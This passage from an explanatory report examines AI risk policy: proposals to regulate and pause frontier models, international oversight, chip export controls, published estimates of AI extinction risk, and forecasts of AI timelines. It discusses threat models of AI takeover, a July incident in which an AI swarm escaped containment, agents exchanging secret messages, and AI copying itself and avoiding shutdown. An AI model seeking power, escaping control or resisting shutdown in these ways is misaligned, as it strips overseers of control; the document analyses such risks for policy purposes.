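Amodei wants much of this in law. In June he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, while AI may go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses" in the same time. He says Anthropic at first supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, because nobody yet knew which risks to write rules for. California, New York and Illinois passed such laws. He now wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft.

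His second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, goes further. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally, and wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. If each generation now takes four months, adding the wait would lengthen the cycle to six or seven months and reduce the number of generations a year from three to at most two. The effect would be smaller if companies could do other development work while they waited. OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before each new threshold.

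David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would protect big companies from competition. He says big companies can afford the fixed costs of compliance, but firms that make many small custom models can't. Amodei's June proposal partly addresses this objection, because it applied only to models above a threshold of computing power. But a high threshold would also exempt smaller models that could be dangerous, including ones that users can download and strip of their safeguards.

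Amodei's rule about internal use would fill an important gap in the European Union's AI Act. The act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and lets the European Commission order a model off the European market. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, says the act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI. But it mainly covers models that companies put on the market, and the research model behind most of the activity in July was not on the market.

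State law is also moving faster than federal law. In September California's governor signed one bill that sets up a framework for independent organisations to verify AI models and another that creates a register of AI auditors. New York's disclosure law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence until a federal regulator sets safety rules. But eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Axios found that the companies' appeals had produced "no new laws, no real enforcement".

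Trump is the largest obstacle to a federal law. He has said he doesn't want restrictions that would put the United States second to China, and in November he said he opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle superintelligence. But his administration has intervened when it saw a threat to national security. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The US government can therefore act quickly on AI without Congress. So far it has used that power on particular models and customers, not to slow development in general.

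### An international brake?

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee AI systems capable of hacking. Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the body would set standards for containing such systems and keep a register of serious incidents. The scientists also want developers to initially keep new frontier models physically disconnected from outside networks. Yann LeCun didn't sign, and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. His argument gives reason to doubt that the incidents foreshadow extinction, but it hardly counts against containment standards, which are meant to prevent engineering failures.

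The proposal gained some support on 30 November, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. But a pact without the United States would leave out most of the leading companies, and Trump's remarks in November make it unlikely that he would join one with binding rules.

The United States and China have at least begun to discuss the subject. In September they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said the countries should work together to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US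 relations* (2026). The US treasury secretary said the two leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, but The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that their disputes over AI chips and export controls remain unresolved.

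### Chips as a point of control

Any agreed slowdown would also need a way to detect cheating. In a June report that Goldstein discusses, Anthropic warned that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a company or country that secretly continued while others paused could gain the lead. Treaties limiting nuclear missiles took decades to develop. Goldstein concludes that governments couldn't enforce a pause without controlling the chip supply.

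Chips give governments a way to control AI development because they are physical objects that very few companies can make. TSMC of Taiwan dominates their production, using printing machines that only ASML makes. The companies that train the leading models need tens of thousands of these chips, in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. Officials can count chips as they leave the factory, refuse export licences and inspect the data centres, but they can't control new training methods in these ways.

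The United States already uses access to its chips to put pressure on China. On 16 November it tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China's government threatened countermeasures. Trump has also suggested that China could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better chips exist.

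These rules slow down Chinese companies but not American ones. They might give American companies a large enough lead to pause without being overtaken, but they also make it harder to get China to agree to a joint slowdown.

Better training methods weaken the lever over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 440 of the same chips in three years:

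10,000 ÷ 2^(36/8) ≈ 440

Inspectors could easily miss a data centre of that size. The companies with the most chips would benefit from the better methods too, so governments could still hold back the most advanced models by controlling chips. But they couldn't rely on those controls to stop others from eventually matching today's models.

Models that anyone can download are even harder to stop, because nobody can recall a file after thousands of people have copied it. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one, and a few hundred might be enough to run a swarm as large as the one in July. Governments would therefore have to act before a company released a dangerous model for download.

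### Sudden and gradual loss of control

The response so far suits a sudden takeover better than a gradual one, because most of it concerns how companies test, contain and monitor their most powerful models. These measures address the failures that made the July attack possible, and the companies adopted some of them within weeks. But even if every company meets the accord's deadlines, the new controls will be only a month old in March 2027, the earliest date in Amodei's forecast of a swarm that could take over the internet. Congress is unlikely to pass a law by then, so people would mainly rely on voluntary controls, and on the next serious failure being small enough to learn from. Shutting down an AI that had spread around the world would be much harder than preventing its escape.

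Almost none of these measures would prevent a gradual loss of control. An auditor who looks for secret messages between agents has no reason to object when a bank replaces its loan officers with an obedient model. Firms can also keep replacing staff with existing models while the next model is on hold. OpenAI's leaders acknowledge part of the problem, warning that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

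In his June essay, Amodei proposes measures against displacement, including insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs, tax incentives for companies that avoid layoffs and, if demand for labour falls permanently, long-term income support. The first two could slow displacement and so preserve some of the bargaining power workers have because they are needed. Income support would keep people fed but wouldn't preserve that power, because people without jobs can't strike.

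The understanding between Trump and Xi about military decisions comes closest to addressing gradual loss of control, because it reserves a role for people even where machines are faster. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless there are clear rules about which decisions people must make. Ministries and companies face the same problem under less pressure. They probably have more time to set such rules than they would have to stop a sudden takeover, but there may be no attack or accident to persuade them to.

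## How likely is any of this within ten years?

People disagree about how much time they have to set such rules, and about what will happen if they fail. Published estimates of the danger from AI differ by a factor of more than a hundred, partly because they concern different events, such as extinction and loss of control, and partly because they cover different periods. Several have no end date.

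| Outcome | Who and when | Probability | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills all humans | Geoffrey Hinton, September 2026 | 10% | Within a decade |
| AI causes human extinction | Geoffrey Hinton, October 2026 | 10–20% | Over the coming decades |
| AI kills all humans | Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 10% | Within a decade |
| AI takes over, possibly leaving people alive | Tao Lin of Anthropic, November 2026 | Under 50% | No date |
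| AI removes humanity "from the equation" | Tao Lin, November 2026 | About 20% | No date |
| AI destroys or disempowers humanity, if nobody slows its development | Nikola Jurkovic of METR, 2026 | About 50% | End of 2030 |
| Catastrophe for human civilisation | Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% | No date |

Hinton gave his September figure in a BBC interview. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* quotes him as calling 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", but also saying that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". A month later he told the *Guardian* that the chance of extinction was 10 to 20% over the coming decades, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). If every decade carried a 10% risk, three decades would carry 27% (1 − 0.9³), so his two figures fit together best if most of the danger comes early. That may be his view, since 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) reports that he used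 to think in terms of 30 to 50 years and now ten or fewer. But he says he isn't predicting anything and only wants to convey that the risk is serious, so his numbers are probably too rough to support this inference.

Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted his estimate on X in support of a colleague who had just resigned. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes the post at length. He thinks today's chatbots carry a low risk of extinction and worries about superintelligence produced by recursive self-improvement. His 10% estimate therefore depends on such superintelligence arriving within the decade.

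IBTimes UK has reported Lin's 20% estimate in two different ways. *'Human Employment Will Go Away'* gives it as the chance of extinction, while *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns* gives it as the chance of losing meaningful control. Business Today quotes him as saying that AI could "completely remove humanity from the equation", which could mean either. Loss of control is the more likely reading, because Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'* reports that he doesn't consider extinction particularly likely.

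Amodei's estimate is even less specific, because it covers catastrophes for human civilisation that could leave billions of people alive. In Știrile ProTV's *Creatorii inteligenței artificiale vorbesc despre extincția speciei umane*, he says he has often put the risk at 10 to 25%, and Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* describes a 2025 interview in which he chose 25%.

Jurkovic gives the shortest timeline. In an open letter at Thanksgiving, he wrote that he was "not sure that we will live to the next". *Worse than Covid?* reports that he saw about a 20% chance that people wouldn't be able to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027. He was speaking for himself, and METR has published no such estimate.

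### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

Surveys avoid relying on the most alarming individual forecasts. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, about 15% of those invited. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The mean was about 16%, because a minority gave very high figures. A 2022 survey with 738 replies had the same median.

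The answers depended on how the question was worded. Some researchers were asked a narrower question, about the same outcome happening because people couldn't control AI systems. Their median was 10%, higher than the median for the broader question, even though a narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. The researchers also gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the automation of every occupation at 2116. The gap between those dates suggests that few of them thought hard about both.

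In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, had 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and 80 experts debate catastrophic risks for several months. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were about 2% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts.

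People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to study its risks, take a job at Anthropic or answer a survey about it. About 42% of the experts in FRI's tournament had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as one of the gravest dangers. Employees of AI companies may also have a financial motive. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, and Prothom Alo reports that some sceptics think frightening warnings make AI look powerful and worth investing in. But selection can also lower employees' estimates, because someone who thought AI would almost certainly kill everyone might refuse to help build it.

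Superforecasters are less exposed to these pressures, but they earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolved within a year or two. In the 2022 tournament they gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Their low estimate is a reason to distrust superforecasters' sense of how fast AI improves, but it's weaker evidence about their views on extinction, because AI could improve quickly without causing extinction.

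Fewer surveys cover displacement. FRI also asked economists about a scenario in which AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks. According to NDTV's *All Humans Will Become Unemployable*, the economists expected the share of American adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for roughly half of the decline, or around 10 million jobs. That would be a serious loss, but far from the end of human employment that Lin predicts.

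### Why the two sides don't converge

FRI then tried to find out why informed people disagree so much. In a project published in 2024, it brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and others sceptical. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or something comparably bad and lasting, while the sceptics gave 0.12%. The two groups spent weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments, and neither moved much towards the other.

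Misunderstanding explained little of the gap. The two groups expected fairly similar things over the next few years, but they disagreed about what would follow and about how much evidence anyone should need before believing in an unprecedented disaster. The sceptics thought large changes would take longer. When FRI asked how likely extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing was within the next thousand years, the sceptics said 30% and the worried group said 40%. Most of the disagreement disappeared over that longer period, which suggests that much of it is about how soon large changes will come.

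### How to build a number

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published the best-known worked estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He broke the danger into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

1. By 2070, developers can afford to build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform people at tasks that bring power (65%).
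2. Developers have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power against people's wishes than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of these systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

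The chance that all six happen is the product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith therefore arrived at about 5%. In a note dated May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The result depends heavily on the two steps he put at 40%, which concern how hard alignment is and whether people could contain the damage. Setting both to 80% would raise the total to about 21%, and setting both to 10% would lower it to 0.3%. That range covers most of the gap between FRI's sceptics and its worried group, and no experiment has yet shown which values are right.

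Carlsmith's estimate is for 2070, so it needs adjusting for a ten-year horizon. Suppose there is a 50% chance that developers can build such systems by the end of 2036, and that half of the catastrophes that would eventually follow happen by then. Keeping his other figures gives:

0.051 × (0.50 ÷ 0.65) × 0.5 ≈ 0.02

That is a 2% chance that humanity permanently loses power to AI within ten years. If a takeover has a 25% chance of ending in extinction, as Greenblatt estimates, the chance of extinction would be 0.5%. Hubinger and Hinton give extinction a 10% chance within the decade. With Greenblatt's figure, that would require at least a 40% chance of takeover, unless they expect extinction to come mainly from people misusing AI. But they may well think a takeover would be deadlier than Greenblatt does.

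### Objections to the arithmetic

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to give a small number even when the conclusion is likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People list several things that must go wrong, give each a modest probability, and forget that the later ones become more likely once the first few have happened. Carlsmith tried to allow for this by making each probability conditional on the earlier steps, but this is hard to do well.

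The chain also describes only one route to catastrophe. Others could include terrorism, a war that AI helps to start, and gradual disempowerment. If four independent routes each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be 18.5% (1 − 0.95⁴). The true figure would probably be lower because the routes share causes. For example, a long slowdown would make all of them less likely within the decade.

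Nate Soares goes further in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), arguing that survival needs many things to go right. Suppose people have to succeed at six tasks, such as solving alignment, getting every company to use the solution and keeping dangerous models out of terrorists' hands. With an 80% chance at each, they would succeed at all six only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). Multiplying probabilities can therefore give a 5% or a 74% chance of disaster, depending on whether disaster or survival is assumed to require every step. It is better to ask whether each step is necessary. People might survive without solving alignment if AI progress stalled, and an AI might not need to do a trillion dollars of visible damage before taking control.

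Some critics reject all such figures. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, called them "absolutely unscientific" in comments to AFP. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said of Hinton's estimate that a number isn't scientific just because a scientist said it. Hinton had already conceded much of this on CNN, saying that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". He now replies to Huang that nobody would get into a car after hearing it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

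Abbass and Huang are right that little evidence supports the numbers. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain can check what happened on a thousand such days, but there is only one humanity, so nobody can check an extinction estimate that way. Hinton's comparison to a car also makes the estimates seem better tested than they are, because engineers have tested a great many cars. But the criticism applies just as much to someone who says the chance is close to zero. In practice, people use these figures to express how worried they are, and the figures are useful mainly for checking whether a person's other beliefs are consistent with that worry.

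### 2027 or 2050?

Most of the risk in the next ten years depends on AI becoming far more capable in that time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects this very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), all the forecasters think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

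The group's dates have moved a lot. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI automating its own research in 2027 and wiping out humanity by about 2030, though Kokotajlo and Lifland noted that this was roughly their most likely timeline and that their median was later. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the group's model gave May 2031 for AI that could replace a company's programmers and July 2034 for superintelligence. Gary Marcus had already celebrated the later dates in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. Then AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for replacing programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in November the forecasters moved their date for the harder milestone of replacing researchers back to 2027.

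Swings of several years within twelve months show how little the evidence narrows down the date, even though it is sensible to change a forecast when new evidence arrives. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows what time horizon on METR's chart AI would need to replace programmers, or whether any would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much faster AI makes programmers. If AI makes programmers twice as fast today and the extra speed doubles every six months, programmers will be nine times as fast in eighteen months (1 + 2³). This result depends on the measurement of today's speed-up, which is also uncertain.

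FRI's current panel of experts forecasts far slower progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey in April and May, the median expert gives an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence will exist before 2100 and, if it does, expects it in 2050. The median superforecaster says 2047. The survey uses a demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel also answered before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. FRI thinks recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

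Different definitions explain part of the gap between 2027 and 2050, but not most of it. For AI to surpass people at AI research in 2027 and still be unable to run a hospital in 2045, automated research would have to be slow to produce other abilities. In HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, cites AI's uneven performance and the "enormous inertia" of the real world as reasons to expect some delay. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* adds that training data make it easier to improve AI up to the human level than beyond it.

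### Has an intelligence explosion begun?

AI that speeds up research doesn't necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, because later improvements may be harder to find. Suppose each generation of models makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last one did, but the next generation takes twice as much research to produce. If one generation takes 12 months, the next takes 16 (12 × 2 ÷ 1.5) and the one after that about 21, so progress slows down even though AI keeps speeding up research.

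If each generation instead made research 1.5 times as fast, the intervals would shrink from 12 months to 8 and then to about 5. Mathematically, an endless series of generations would fit into three years, but the shortage of chips and the time that experiments take would stop the process long before that. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for one such limit in their scenario. They estimate that about half of past progress came from better algorithms and half from more computing power, so improving algorithms four times as fast only roughly doubles the overall pace.

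The strongest evidence for the fast view is METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled and that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7), which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But they report that METR wouldn't be surprised by any overall speedup from 1.3 to 3 times. The same calculation gives a range of 1.2 to 2.4 for AI's contribution, which could therefore be modest or already very large.

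A September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers on the possibility of an intelligence explosion is more cautious about dates. According to the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, it says that in some tentative extrapolations, AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. That would be about a year later than AI Futures expects and decades earlier than FRI's panel does.

The evidence so far shows that AI development is speeding up but still depends on people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much worse at choosing goals. It describes that weakness as the gap between present AI and a system that could design its own successor. METR found in the autumn that people were still running Anthropic's research. A single estimate of the pace can't show that the acceleration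 is self-sustaining, because that would require the speed-up to keep growing even without faster growth in staff, money or chips.

### What could happen on each timeline

If much more capable systems arrive in 2027, as AI Futures forecasts, they would have about nine of the ten years in which to act. A takeover or extinction through a designed disease would then be possible. To outlive humanity, an AI would still need robots and industry, which Cotra expects within about ten years and Lee in about fifty. Machines could take over most office work within the ten years, but physical work would take longer.

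If general AI arrives in the mid-2030s, a takeover could happen near the end of the ten years, but people would have several more years of failures to learn from. By then, firms and governments might depend on AI for many decisions. It would be too early to say that people had permanently lost control, because nobody would yet have seriously tried to take it back.

If AI that beats professionals at everything arrives around 2050, a takeover by superintelligence or the loss of nearly all jobs would be very unlikely within ten years. Attacks by terrorists who use AI, or harm from badly contained agents such as the swarm Amodei fears could take over the internet, would be less unlikely because neither requires AI that capable. Gradual disempowerment could also begin within ten years, since a ministry can come to depend on a system that is only cheap and fairly good.

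### Signs to watch for

AI Futures' forecast is the easiest to check. If AI companies are still competing to hire human researchers in 2028, and haven't deliberately slowed down, the group will have been wrong about 2027. Before then, outside evaluators could repeat METR's assessment at several companies. A speed-up that rose from twofold to threefold or fourfold within a year would be hard to reconcile with a median of 2050. If it stayed at twofold, that would suggest that AI had removed the easy delays and that the remaining ones were harder to remove.

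Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* mentions that OpenAI has proposed another measure, based on its models' perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The score is taken before the training that turns the model into an assistant. It could reveal faster progress that a company hadn't released as a product, but a model can get better at predicting text without getting better at judging which research is worth doing. We would learn more about Anthropic's gap by testing whether AI can choose productive research questions by itself.

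These signs concern speed and wouldn't settle how dangerous fast progress is. FRI's two groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring their estimates of catastrophe closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The groups' estimates were roughly 20 percentage points apart, and FRI calculated that learning the answer would narrow that gap by only about one point on average. An AI that kept seeking power after its task was over would be stronger evidence, because it would bear directly on the steps Carlsmith put at 40%.
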